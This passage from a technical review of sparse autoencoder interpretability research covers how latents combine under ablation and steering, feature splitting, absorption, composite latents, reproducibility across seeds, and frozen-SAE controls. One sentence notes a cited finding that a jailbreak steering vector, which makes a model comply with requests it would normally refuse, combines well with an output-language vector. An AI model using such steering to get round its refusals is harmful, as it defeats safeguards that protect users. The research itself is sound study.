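For each prompt, the researchers took the 16 most active latents in one layer and sampled 384 of their 65,536 subsets. They used 256 of these subsets to fit the additive rule and the other 128 to test it.

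The median residual was between 0.015 and 0.082 in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour, so an additive rule explained more than 90% of the variation on a typical prompt. This supports the view that each latent contributes part of the combined effect.

But the result could have little to do with SAEs. If the later layers responded almost linearly to these edits, any way of dividing up the activation would look additive. To test this, the researchers replaced the 16 contributions with 16 random mixtures of them, which they call rotations. The rotations span the same space and have the same total as the original contributions. The table compares the median residuals on 100 prompts per behaviour.

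| | Gemma 3 4B, latents | Gemma 3 4B, rotated | Mistral 7B, latents | Mistral 7B, rotated | Llama 3.1 8B, latents | Llama 3.1 8B, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 0.041 | 0.083 | 0.023 | 0.058 | 0.059 | 0.166 |
| Verb agreement | 0.033 | 0.076 | 0.022 | 0.120 | 0.019 | 0.070 |
| Pronouns | 0.039 | 0.081 | 0.024 | 0.141 | 0.109 | 0.149 |
| Facts | 0.056 | 0.094 | 0.055 | 0.133 | 0.080 | 0.138 |
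| Indirect object | 0.021 | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.038 | 0.049 | 0.079 |
| Greater number | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.065 | 0.066 | 0.063 | 0.178 |

The SAE's latents were more additive than random mixtures of latents in all 18 comparisons, although the difference was negligible for numbers in Mistral and small for indirect objects in Gemma. This partly answers the objection that one can divide any vector into parts in many ways, since latents are better parts than random mixtures if the aim is to predict their combined effects. However, random mixtures are a weak baseline, and the comparison does not show that latents are the best parts available.

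Several other results limit how far these low residuals generalise. Halving the size of each removal lowered the residual in eight of nine settings. One would expect this of any smooth function, since small changes have nearly linear effects. SpARE multiplies its edits by two or three, so their effects may be less additive than those of these ablations.

The residual also depends on the layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the residual for comparing numbers was 0.32 at layer 8, 0.13 at layer 16, 0.06 at layer 21 and 0.21 at layer 27. The main results for this model come from layer 21, whereas SpARE edits the closely related Llama 3 8B at layers 13 to 16. In most settings the residual fell from early to late layers. It usually fell for the rotated mixtures too, so part of the reason is that fewer layers remain in which the effects can interact.

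The residual also tends to grow with the number of latents. For the number comparison in Gemma 3 1B, it rose from 0.046 with six latents to 0.087 with twenty. Nobody has measured it for several hundred latents.

### What pairs add

Ma and colleagues then added a term to the rule for each of the 120 pairs of latents. They ranked the held-out subsets by predicted effect and compared this ranking with the true one. The average rank correlation rose from 0.978 to 0.996, improving in all 18 settings. Adding 120 random triples instead gave worse rankings in every setting, so the improvement does not come merely from having more terms.

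The additive rule's ranking was already close to perfect, so including pairs could improve it only slightly. Pairs matter more for some practical questions, such as whether removing a given set of latents would raise or lower the score. The additive rule got this wrong in 5% to 13% of cases, depending on the setting, compared with 2% to 11% when pairs were included. In the number comparison, pairs accounted for about 71% of the additive rule's residual in Llama but only 28% in Gemma.

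An SAE's reconstruction error predicts these mistakes poorly. Across six SAEs for Gemma 3 1B, prompts with a higher additivity residual tended to have more errors about the direction of the effect, with correlations of 0.27 to 0.43 for three behaviours. Reconstruction error's correlations with these direction errors were between −0.11 and −0.01.

### Combining latents that steer

Effects were much less additive when Ma and colleagues steered with latents instead of ablating them. They used 16 latents that Cho and colleagues had published with CorrSteer, each from a different layer of Llama 3.1 8B, at their published strengths. They measured the model's accuracy with each of 1,024 combinations of these latents on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning.

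| | Unexplained variance | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Individual effects only | 0.642 | 0.587 |
| Individual effects and pairs | 0.389 | 0.779 |

The best additive rule for these latents predicts their combined effects poorly. Even for pairs, it left more than a third of the variance unexplained. This is the best evidence against treating a steering set as a list of independent controls.

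The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain the gap. A steering edit in one layer changes the stream that edits in later layers act on, whereas the ablations were all in one layer. Steering also adds directions that may not have been active on the prompt. Finally, accuracy is a coarse measure because it counts each answer as either right or wrong. Two latents that each move the model halfway to a correct answer would change the accuracy only when combined, even if their effects on the answer's score add up exactly.

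The results also varied by subject. On the 100 chemistry questions, adding pairs raised the rank correlation from 0.32 to 0.71. The correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.42 on law, and slightly on mathematics, economics and engineering. With only 100 questions per subject, some of the estimated pair effects were probably noise.

Research on ordinary steering vectors, which need no SAE, suggests that overlap between directions is one reason combining them can fail. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) found that two vectors combine well when they are nearly at right angles and each acts at a suitable layer and strength. A vector for the output language worked together with one for jailbreaking (getting a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse). Language and conciseness overlapped more in later layers, where combining them was less reliable. *On the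 Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) found that applying two vectors at once weakened the intended traits by at least 15% with every method it tried, and that one trait often dominated the other.

### Three latents with a distinctive joint effect

Feature directions can be nearly at right angles and still interact. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three philosophical latents in Qwen3-1.7B whose directions overlap little. Answers to ordinary instructions, such as a request for a recipe, contained placeholders only when they suppressed the latents together. The random directions they used for comparison are a weak control, because these may not correspond to anything the model uses.

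Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen therefore added a stricter, preregistered control using five other triples of latents that are active on ordinary instructions but unrelated to the philosophical vocabulary. Each triple had similarly small overlaps and almost the same combined length as the original, so suppressing it pushed the stream about as far. The placeholder pattern appeared in none of the 360 answers, compared with 7 of 72 for the original triple.

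Depending on the triple, between 8% and 54% of the answers from the unrelated triples broke down in other ways, compared with 4% for the original triple. The original triple therefore differs in the kind of damage it causes. The test for placeholders also looks for particular codes that the original triple produced, such as "Vc. 100+", so it could miss another triple that emptied the text of content in a different way. The evidence for the effect comes from only seven answers, six of which were about soup or tyres.

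Three latents also push the stream further than one. Doubling the strength on the philosophy latent alone, to match the total push, produced placeholders in 1 of 90 answers. This is well below 7 of 72, but with so few cases the difference is uncertain. Strength can have a large effect when the latents are amplified. Amplifying all three put philosophical vocabulary into 89% of answers to the ordinary instructions. Amplifying only the philosophy latent did so in none of the answers at the same strength, but in 56% at double the strength. Much of the apparent cooperation between the latents therefore came from crossing a threshold.

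Results in the other models are similarly mixed. In Gemma 2 2B, amplifying three related latents ruined 58% of answers to ordinary instructions. Amplifying one of them at the same strength ruined none, and random directions with the same total push ruined 2%. In Llama 3.1 8B, suppressing three latents ruined 21% of answers and suppressing one at a matched total push ruined 12.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. There is solid evidence in all three models that particular latents do damage that random directions do not, but weaker evidence that combining latents matters beyond increasing the total push.

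### Does an added meaning only add latents?

The studies discussed so far keep the prompt fixed and change the latents. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, instead add a compatible meaning to the prompt and examine how the set of active latents changes. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so if latents simply added up, the set for "yellow shovel" would be the union of the sets for "shovel" and "yellow".

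Under ideal conditions, an SAE can respond to a sum of directions with nearly the same latents that it activates for each direction separately. Bolik and colleagues built artificial activations by adding up known directions that were nearly at right angles, and trained ReLU SAEs on them. They recorded which latents were active for one direction, for another, and for the sum of the two. In a 50-dimensional space, the set for the sum closely matched the union of the separate sets. Three measures of agreement, which account for missing latents, extra latents or both, were mostly between 0.8 and 1. The same held with 5,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions if the SAE was wide enough, though it did not need one latent per direction.

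For real models, they wrote 200 sequences that start with a noun and add up to five adjectives, one at a time. They compared the latents active on the noun's own tokens with and without the adjectives. With $A_0$ for the latents active on the bare noun and $A_k$ for those active on the noun after $k$ adjectives, the loss rate is

$$R_k = \frac{|A_0 \setminus A_k|}{|A_0|}$$

If a noun activates 40 latents by itself and 25 of them stay active when the noun follows "yellow", the loss rate is 15/40, or 37.5%, however many new latents appear. If adjectives only added latents, the loss rate would be zero.

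In practice it was usually between 20% and 60%. With one adjective, it tended to increase with depth and levelled off near 50% in the deeper layers. With five, it was about 20 percentage points higher than with one. The first adjective generally caused the largest single change, perhaps because it turns a bare noun into a description, which later adjectives only extend.

TopK SAEs always have $k$ active latents per token, so they cannot pass this test. If $k$ is 40 and the adjective activates ten new latents, ten old ones have to drop out, and the loss rate is 25% even if the model has preserved everything about the noun. But this limit cannot fully explain the losses, because ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs don't have it and also lost many latents.

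A latent that disappears from one layer may already have had its effect in an earlier one. Bolik and colleagues applied each layer's SAE to the earlier layers and found that many lost latents had been active there. In the middle of the network in the Gemma models, this was typically true of 50% to 80% of lost latents. Most of the lost latents that had been active earlier were active on the noun itself. In Gemma 3 270M, about 80% of them had raw outputs close to zero on the noun, so they had faded rather than been strongly suppressed, but in Mistral 7B nearly all had clearly negative outputs.

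Two familiar explanations account for only part of the loss. The first is that new directions can interfere with old ones because they are not exactly at right angles. Adding random latents' directions to the stream switched off many active latents in some layers, but it did not reproduce the increase in losses with depth. The second is that a specific latent might replace a general one, as when a latent for "yellow shovel" replaces one for "shovel". But Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to discourage such replacement, had similar losses.

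The test doesn't include changes that preserve meaning, such as paraphrases, for comparison, so some of the loss may reflect sensitivity to any added word. A change in the active set also doesn't show that the model's behaviour changes. The results still matter for anyone who identifies a functional set on one kind of prompt, because a small change in wording could switch off many of its members. Hoang and colleagues guarded against this by requiring their latents to be active on nearly all prompts for a task. SpARE keeps a fixed list and removes only the latents on it that are active.

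### Autoencoders with interaction terms

If latents interact, one response is to build the interactions into the autoencoder. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, argue that an ordinary SAE has no good way to represent "Starbucks". It can learn a separate latent for the company, which hides the connection to "star" and "coffee", or activate those two latents together, which looks the same as a text that mentions stars and coffee. PolySAE leaves the encoder unchanged and adds products of activation values to the decoder:

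$$\hat{h} = b + \sum_i z_i\, a_i + \lambda_2 \sum_{i,j} z_i z_j\, b_{ij} + \lambda_3 \sum_{i,j,k} z_i z_j z_k\, c_{ijk}$$

The vectors $a_i$ are ordinary decoder directions, while $b_{ij}$ and $c_{ijk}$ are directions for pairs and triples of latents. If "star" has an activation of 2 and "coffee" has an activation of 3, their pair direction gets a weight of 6$\lambda_2$. If "coffee" is inactive, the weight is zero. A latent's contribution therefore depends on which others are active. Storing a separate direction for every pair of 16,384 latents would be impractical, so PolySAE builds them all from a small number of shared components, which makes the autoencoder for GPT-2 Small only about 3% larger.

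Across four language models and three types of SAE, PolySAE's latents were better at identifying the category of a text. The F1 score of the best single latent, a measure of accuracy that penalises both misses and false alarms, rose by an average of 8 points. The gain was about 12 points in GPT-2 Small and 3 in Gemma 2 2B, the largest model. How strongly two latents interacted was almost uncorrelated with how often they occurred together (0.06), so the pair terms do not just reflect common combinations. GPT-4o-mini judged 12% of 70,000 pairs to be highly interpretable as a combination of their two parts.

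These results show that interaction terms can make individual latents cleaner, but they are weaker evidence that the model itself combines features by multiplication. PolySAE includes the ordinary SAE as a special case, so it should reconstruct activations more accurately than the ordinary SAE if multiplication captures something that addition misses. But PolySAE's error was slightly higher in seven of the twelve comparisons and lower in only three.

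The steering test also doesn't establish whether the effects of features add up, because Koromilas and colleagues steered with the sum of two individual feature directions, $a_i + a_j$, and not with the pair direction. PolySAE's sum promoted the intended word more than the corresponding sum from an ordinary SAE for 21 of 27 concepts. When they steered GPT-2 with the directions for "Canada" and "oil" on a prompt about a controversial cross-border pipeline, PolySAE's directions led to Keystone XL, the intended answer. The ordinary SAE's directions led to Trans Mountain, another Canadian oil pipeline.

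*Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) and its successor, *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026), describe autoencoders in which each latent is a quadratic function of the activation. Each latent therefore depends on products of the activation's entries rather than products of latents. One such latent could respond equally to every point on a circle, for example by computing $x_1^2 + x_2^2$, whereas an ordinary SAE tends to divide the circle among several latents.

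*Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) estimates more directly how much interactions contribute to reconstruction. Claflin trained an SAE on OpenLLaMA-3B, then trained a second network to predict the SAE's errors from weighted sums of its latents and products of pairs of latents. The second network reduced the error by 23%, but 95.5% of that correction came from the weighted sums and only 4.5% from the products. Training the SAE and the second network together reduced the error by 41%, again mostly through the weighted sums. Claflin suggests that a much larger ordinary SAE might learn some of what the weighted sums capture.

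He also looked for interactions in the model's output by training another SAE on the second network's internal activity. Changing one of that SAE's latents affected formal and casual words differently depending on whether they were emotional (p = 0.027). The result is only suggestive because he had picked this latent from 7,500 for its sensitivity to those same two properties.

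## Are single features and groups properties of the model or of the autoencoder?

When Hoang and colleagues applied the same selection rule to three SAEs for the same layer, it selected 78 latents for rule completion in one SAE and about 20 in each of the other two. The model was the same each time, so the difference must come from the autoencoders. This is a problem for interpreting both groups and single latents as properties of the model. A functional group may be one property that an SAE has split across several latents. A single latent that seems to carry a function may be a mixture of several properties, or one that another training run would not have produced.

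### Splitting

Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs of three sizes on Claude 3 Sonnet. The SAE with about one million latents had one for San Francisco, the one with four million had two, and the one with 34 million had eleven. This is called feature splitting. A small SAE has to use its latents for broad categories, while a large one can reduce its error further by giving narrower categories their own latents. We therefore can't infer from the counts whether the model itself has one San Francisco feature or eleven.

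In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether some size of SAE yields the complete list of a model's basic features. They moved latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some of these latents improved the smaller SAE, so they captured information that it had missed. Others could replace latents that the smaller SAE already had. A larger SAE therefore captures new information and also represents some of the same information with different latents. Either difference could explain why a function takes ten latents in one SAE and three in another.

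Splitting can make a single feature look like a set. Suppose a latent is active whenever the model answers from the passage and never when it answers from memory. If the two cases are equally common, the latent's mutual information with the choice between passage and memory is 1 bit. Suppose a larger SAE then splits this latent into four, for questions about people, places, dates and organisations, each covering a quarter of the passage cases. Each new latent scores only 0.14 bits. A method like SpARE would select all four, and steering with one would work on only a quarter of the questions. But for any one question, a single latent would still be enough to tell whether the model answered from the passage or from memory.

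### Absorption

When a feature splits by subject, the resulting latents are still easy to recognise. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a less visible problem. A latent that seems to track a general property is inactive in some cases where the property is present, and a more specific latent represents the property instead.

"A is for Absorption" studies whether Gemma 2 2B knows the first letter of a word. One sparse autoencoder latent in layer 3 seems to respond to words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. But it is inactive on "short", although the model can name that word's first letter. A latent for the word itself is active instead.

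The sparsity penalty can favor folding a general feature into the latent for a more specific one. Let "starts with S" and "is the word *short*" be two directions at right angles, each present with strength 1. An SAE with one latent for each has a total activation of 2 on this word. If the "short" latent instead points halfway between the two directions, it can reconstruct the word equally well on its own, with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. The general latent stays off for "short" but works as before on other words that start with S. The penalty can be reduced this way whenever one feature always implies another, as "short" implies "starts with S".

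Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When they changed the data so that feature 1 occurred only with feature 0, the latent for feature 0 stopped responding whenever feature 1 was present, and the latent for feature 1 pointed in the direction of both features combined.

In Gemma, they checked that the "short" latent supplies the first letter. Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main latent's. But its activation is about five times the main latent's, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Ablating it affected the model's answer for this word far more than ablating any other latent. When they removed the part of its direction along the probe before ablating it, the effect disappeared.

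"A is for Absorption" separates absorption from ordinary splitting before measuring how common absorption is. The paper trains probes on the best latent for each letter, then on the best two, and so on. If adding a latent raises the F1 score by more than 0.03, that latent counts as part of a split. One SAE had separate latents for capital and lower-case L, so adding the second latent raised the score considerably, whereas a second latent for N made little difference.

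They then looked at words on which all of a letter's split latents were inactive but a probe on the full residual stream still identified the letter. They counted a word as a case of absorption if the latent with the largest ablation effect had a cosine similarity with the probe above 0.025 and changed the score for the correct letter by at least 1 more than the next latent did. The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of words that the probe classified correctly.

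Every SAE tested showed absorption, including ReLU and TopK SAEs for other models. Wider SAEs and those with fewer active latents showed more. The measure probably underestimates absorption because it misses cases where several latents share the absorbed property or the main latent is still weakly active.

Because of absorption, a probe may need many latents to recover a property that the model represents with one direction. It needs the general latent and every specific latent that fills one of its gaps. The same could happen to a functional feature. If the model had one direction for relying on the passage, and certain kinds of passage always activated it, latents for those kinds of passage could absorb it. These latents would be hard to find because each would be active on few prompts and its label would describe the subject of the passage. Nobody has shown that this happens in knowledge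 selection, but it would produce a long list of apparently unrelated latents with weak individual effects.

### Latents that stand for combinations

An SAE can also make the opposite error and use one latent for several features that often occur together. Smith's example, in which an SAE learns "red circle" instead of "red" and "circle", was hypothetical, but *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* reports an experiment of this kind. Each input combined one of two features from one group, such as colours, with one of two from another, such as shapes. A small network compressed these four features into two dimensions, storing the two colours at opposite ends of one axis and the two shapes at opposite ends of another. SAEs trained on this network mostly learned the four colour-shape pairs instead of the four individual features, for almost every learning rate and penalty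 weight.

The penalty again explains much of the result. Let $a$ be the strength of the colour and $b$ that of the shape. Latents for the true features have a total activation of $a + b$. Latents for the pairs point diagonally between the axes, which gives

$$\frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}} + \frac{|a-b|}{\sqrt{2}} = \sqrt{2}\,\max(a, b)$$

If the two strengths are always equal, using pairs reduces the penalty by 29%. If they vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the average penalty is 0.94 for pairs and 1 for the true features, so pairs still have a slight advantage.

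The sparsity penalty favours the true features if they often occur alone, because a lone colour of strength $a$ has a penalty of $a$ with its own latent and $1.41a$ with latents for pairs. When 75% of the inputs contained only one feature, the SAEs found true features more often, but not reliably. The penalty therefore can't be the whole explanation, and training may sometimes get stuck in a worse solution.

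The example is also unusually favourable to pairs, because it has as many pairs as features. With ten colours and ten shapes, there would be 20 features but 100 pairs, so an SAE would need many more latents to represent the pairs. According to the post, SAEs should recover the true features as the groups grow, unless particular features nearly always occur together.

Leask and colleagues found composite latents in SAEs for real language models. They trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. It rebuilds each direction from a few parts, as an ordinary SAE rebuilds an activation. A latent for Einstein, for example, broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The latents of a large SAE were often combinations of latents from a smaller one.

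*Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*, a post about the same method, explains why we should expect this. Whenever the model represents Einstein, it probably also represents physics and Germanness, so the sparsest solution is a single latent that sums all three. Absorption happens for the same reason. The Einstein latent looks like a compound, while the general "German" latent fails to activate on Einstein.

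A single latent that controls a behaviour may thus merge several features, and steering with it would change all of them at once. But a meta-SAE is also an SAE, so the parts it finds may be no more basic than the latents it splits. Even if those parts are easy to interpret, the model may not use them separately.

### A task with known variables

An SAE is easier to judge when we know which variables the model uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, therefore used a task that earlier researchers had analysed in detail. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", GPT-2 Small should continue with "Mary". Its attention heads use three variables to do this: the name that appears once, the name that appears twice, and which of them comes first.

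Makelov and colleagues computed a vector for each value of each variable directly from labelled prompts, without an SAE. For "Mary" as the right answer, the vector is the average activation $a$ on prompts with that answer, minus the average over all prompts:

$$u_{\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[a \mid \text{answer is Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[a]$$

They approximated any activation as the overall average plus three such vectors, one per variable. To change the answer from Mary to Anna, they subtracted the vector for Mary and added the one for Anna. An edit counted as accurate if the model then predicted the same next word as it did with the activation from a prompt that contained the new name.

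The equivalent edit with an SAE removes one latent and adds one. Edits with ordinary ReLU SAEs were much less accurate than edits with the supervised vectors, even when the SAEs were trained on prompts from this task, and allowing more latents per edit helped only slightly. ReLU SAEs trained on general web text did even worse. TopK SAEs trained on the task, with three active latents per activation, came close to the supervised vectors, but mainly when a search picked the latents that best produced the desired activation rather than those that best matched the names.

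Makelov and colleagues also checked how much of the original activation each edit replaced. An SAE with one latent for every combination of the three variables could pass the accuracy test by swapping one latent for another, but the swap would overwrite all three variables, not just the name.

These results show that a suitable SAE can represent a value the model uses with about one latent, while an unsuitable SAE for the same model cannot. "Mary" may take one latent, but the whole variable takes one for every possible name, so whether the answer's name is a single feature or a set depends on whether we mean the value or the variable. The main limitation is that the prompts all follow a few templates and the researchers had to know the variables in advance. Nobody has an equally detailed account of the model's variables for knowledge selection.

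### Do the same latents return in another training run?

If latents were properties of the model, training a second SAE on the same activations should produce the same ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) compares SAEs that differ only in the random seed that sets their initial weights. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on a feedforward network in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents were shared.

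Too little training data could be part of the explanation. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, October 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. It paired each latent with one in the reference to maximise the total similarity of all pairs, once by encoder directions and once by decoder directions. A latent has an agreed counterpart if both pairings select the same partner. It counts as shared only if both cosine similarities also exceed 0.7. The table gives the percentages for Gemma 2 2B. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents instead of the number on each token.

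| Training tokens | ReLU, agreed counterpart | ReLU, shared | BatchTopK, agreed counterpart | BatchTopK, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 76.2 | 28.4 | 66.6 | 2.2 |
| 25 million | 83.1 | 41.1 | 80.2 | 16.9 |
| 50 million | 85.3 | 47.3 | 83.5 | 28.9 |

More latents are shared when the SAEs are trained on more data, but fewer than half were shared even with 50 million tokens. By then, the SAEs' reconstructions were already almost as good as the reference's, so an SAE can reconstruct well without having learned a stable set of latents.

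An agreed counterpart is a weak match, because the two latents can respond to different kinds of text. One latent in the ReLU SAE trained on 5 million tokens responded to the word "average" in statistical text, while its partner in the reference SAE responded to LaTeX code and other mathematical formatting. Two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe also have the same index number in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely unless the SAEs had started from the same random weights. SAEs that start from different weights might agree less often.

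Ghosh and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues, *Unstable features, reproducible subspaces*, which found that latents that vary between seeds tend to cluster in low-dimensional subspaces that recur across seeds. Different runs would then divide the same subspace differently, just as many pairs of axes can describe the same plane. If so, a group of latents could be reproducible even though none of its members is, which would favour studying groups over single latents. But the unstable latents contributed little to reconstruction or prediction, so the finding may not apply to latents that control important functions.

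### What counts as the same latent?

The share of latents that recur depends on how one compares them. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, November 2026) distinguishes three kinds of similarity. Two latents may have similar decoder directions, be active on the same text, or change the model's output in the same way when removed. The first two can disagree completely, because latents with identical directions might never be active together and latents with perpendicular directions might always be.

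They measure similarity of activity by

$$\rho_{jk} = \frac{\text{average of } z_j z_k}{\sqrt{(\text{average of } z_j^2)\,(\text{average of } z_k^2)}}$$

where $z_j$ and $z_k$ are the two latents' activation values. If the rest of the model were linear, the similarity of their effects would be $\rho_{jk}$ multiplied by the cosine between the output changes that their directions cause. Two latents that are rarely active together could then not have similar effects by this measure, even if both push the output the same way when active.

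The formula also shows how splitting lowers similarity. Suppose one SAE has a latent that another SAE splits into parts with the same decoder direction, each active on different text. A part with a share $q$ of the original latent's energy (its average squared activation) has a similarity of $\sqrt{q}$ to the original. Each part's similarity is 0.71 if there are two equal parts and 0.5 if there are four. A one-to-one comparison could pair the original with only one of the four parts, and might reject even that pair as too dissimilar, although the four parts together match the original perfectly.

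Suvorikova and colleagues therefore allow partial matches. They distribute each latent's energy over the latents of the other SAE, sending as much as possible to latents with similar activity. In two SAEs trained from different seeds on a very small language model, they found a pair of latents, one from each SAE, that responded most strongly to "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about families, 98.75% of the first latent's energy went to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the energy the second received, so the second latent covers almost everything the first does and much more.

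In three larger models, the match was worst among latents with little energy. Low-energy latents that together had about 10% of an SAE's energy accounted for 28% to 40% of the total mismatch, while the highest-energy latents that together had 50% accounted for 16% to 29%. A long list of weakly active latents is therefore less likely to recur in another SAE than a short list of strongly active ones. These experiments only compared when latents are active, so they don't show whether matched latents have the same effects on the model.

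### Autoencoders with frozen random parts

An SAE may even be able to pass the usual tests without learning the model's features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first trained SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. But three types recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common ones, and TopK SAEs recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK SAEs recovered 99.9%, so that version of the problem was solvable. In the same setting, a BatchTopK SAE found only three of the 3,200 features (with a cosine similarity above 0.8) but explained about 67% of the variance.

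The experiments on real activations used SAEs in which some parts stayed at or near their random starting values. One version froze the decoder directions. Another trained them but kept each one's cosine similarity with its starting direction at 0.8 or more. A third froze the encoder directions, which largely determine when each latent is active, and trained the thresholds and the decoder.

The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with an average of 160 active latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, averaged over three seeds. Probing measures how accurately one or five latents identify properties such as a person's profession or the language of a text, where guessing gives 0.5. Causal editing swaps selected latent values between two entities to change one attribute without changing the others, as in Hoang and colleagues' test with city facts. Its score averages how often the target attribute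 changes and how often the others stay the same.

| | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Decoder nearly frozen | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that frozen SAEs match trained ones on the standard tests. They report that frozen SAEs scored 0.69 on probing and 0.73 on causal editing, while trained SAEs scored 0.72 on both. The nearly frozen SAE's latents were also almost as easy to describe, scoring 0.88 against 0.90. With tens of thousands of latents, some will match a given concept by chance, so a latent with a plausible label and good probing accuracy is weak evidence that the SAE has found something the model uses.

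But the two headline figures come from different frozen SAEs, and neither matched the trained SAE on both tests. The frozen decoder's 0.554 on causal editing is a poor result. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would never make the intended change but would never disturb anything else either. The nearly frozen decoder did as well as the trained one, but it could still learn a good deal. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random start can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any chosen direction perpendicular to that start. The researchers also trained the rest of the SAE as usual in every version.

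The paper's own significance tests, which cover two models and several ways of setting the random values, also favour training. Fully trained SAEs did significantly better in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 of 30 for one-latent probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing.

The tests may be part of the problem. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) repeated the same tests on the same SAE. For one-latent probing, two single runs had to differ by 0.035 for the difference to be reliable, but the gap between the trained SAE and the frozen decoder was only 0.029. A newer version with 113 data sets instead of five needed a difference of only 0.004. Two other common benchmarks gave SAEs lower scores the longer they had trained. Chanin's audit doesn't directly reply to Korznikov and colleagues, but it suggests that small gaps can reflect insensitive tests as well as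 poor SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues also present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on SAEs.

Korznikov and colleagues argue against the idea that SAEs learn features collectively, with groups of latents representing what no single latent does, because the best frozen SAEs were only 3.0% to 7.9% behind the trained ones when a probe used five latents. This is a weak test of a functional set, since probing measures what an observer can read and not what the model does. Their table also shows that training helps more with five latents (a gap of 5 points) than with one (3 points).

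Makelov and colleagues had also tried a frozen decoder, and it edited names much less accurately than a trained one. The number of latents in each edit may explain the difference. Makelov and colleagues removed and added only a few, while the causal editing test uses a learned selection from the whole SAE. Hoang and colleagues' learned selection for facts about cities contained thousands of latents. Even random directions can add up to roughly the right change when there are thousands of them, but an edit with only two latents needs at least one that already points in nearly the right direction. The number of latents an edit needs may therefore reveal more about an SAE than whether the edit succeeds.

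### What to check

These findings have different consequences for the two kinds of claim.

| Finding | A claimed functional set could be | A claimed single feature could be |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | one property divided by context | a fragment that works only in some contexts |
| Absorption | a general latent and the specific ones that fill its gaps | a latent with unnoticed exceptions |
| Composition | larger than it looks, if some members combine several properties | a frequent combination of properties |
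| Poor reproducibility | one of many ways to describe the same subspace | a product of one training run |
| Success of frozen SAEs | enough arbitrary directions to build the right edit | a chance match among thousands of latents |

Repeating the analysis on SAEs trained with other seeds would test reproducibility. It would be best to select the latents from scratch in each SAE, since a search for one-to-one matches could miss a latent that has split. For steering sets in the same layer, one can also compare the total vector each set adds to the residual stream. If two SAEs yield different latents but nearly the same total, the direction is probably a property of the model and the particular set of latents a property of the SAE.

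Comparing SAEs of different widths would show whether splitting is responsible. If a set grows from three latents to thirty in a larger SAE while its total effect stays the same, the number of latents is little evidence about the model. If one latent in a small SAE steers as well as the whole set in a large one, the set may be a single feature that the large SAE split, although the small SAE could also have merged several features. Checking which latents are active together would help distinguish these cases, because fragments of one feature should rarely be active on the same token.

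Trying different types of SAE also matters. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that each type can detect only some of the concepts in a model's activations, depending on its built-in assumptions. SpARE has worked with both JumpReLU and TopK SAEs, but Zhao and colleagues did not compare two types on the same model. That comparison would show whether SpARE's selection depends on the SAE. A frozen SAE would be another useful control. If SpARE needed about as many frozen latents as trained ones to steer equally well, there would be no reason to think the trained latents represent the choice between memory and context any better than the frozen ones.

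Some findings have been partly replicated across SAEs. The Arabic latent that Bricken and colleagues studied had a close match in a second SAE, which came from a separately trained model. For functional sets, the best example is from Hoang and colleagues, whose selected latents affected the model more than random ones did in all three types of SAE, though the size of the difference varied widely.
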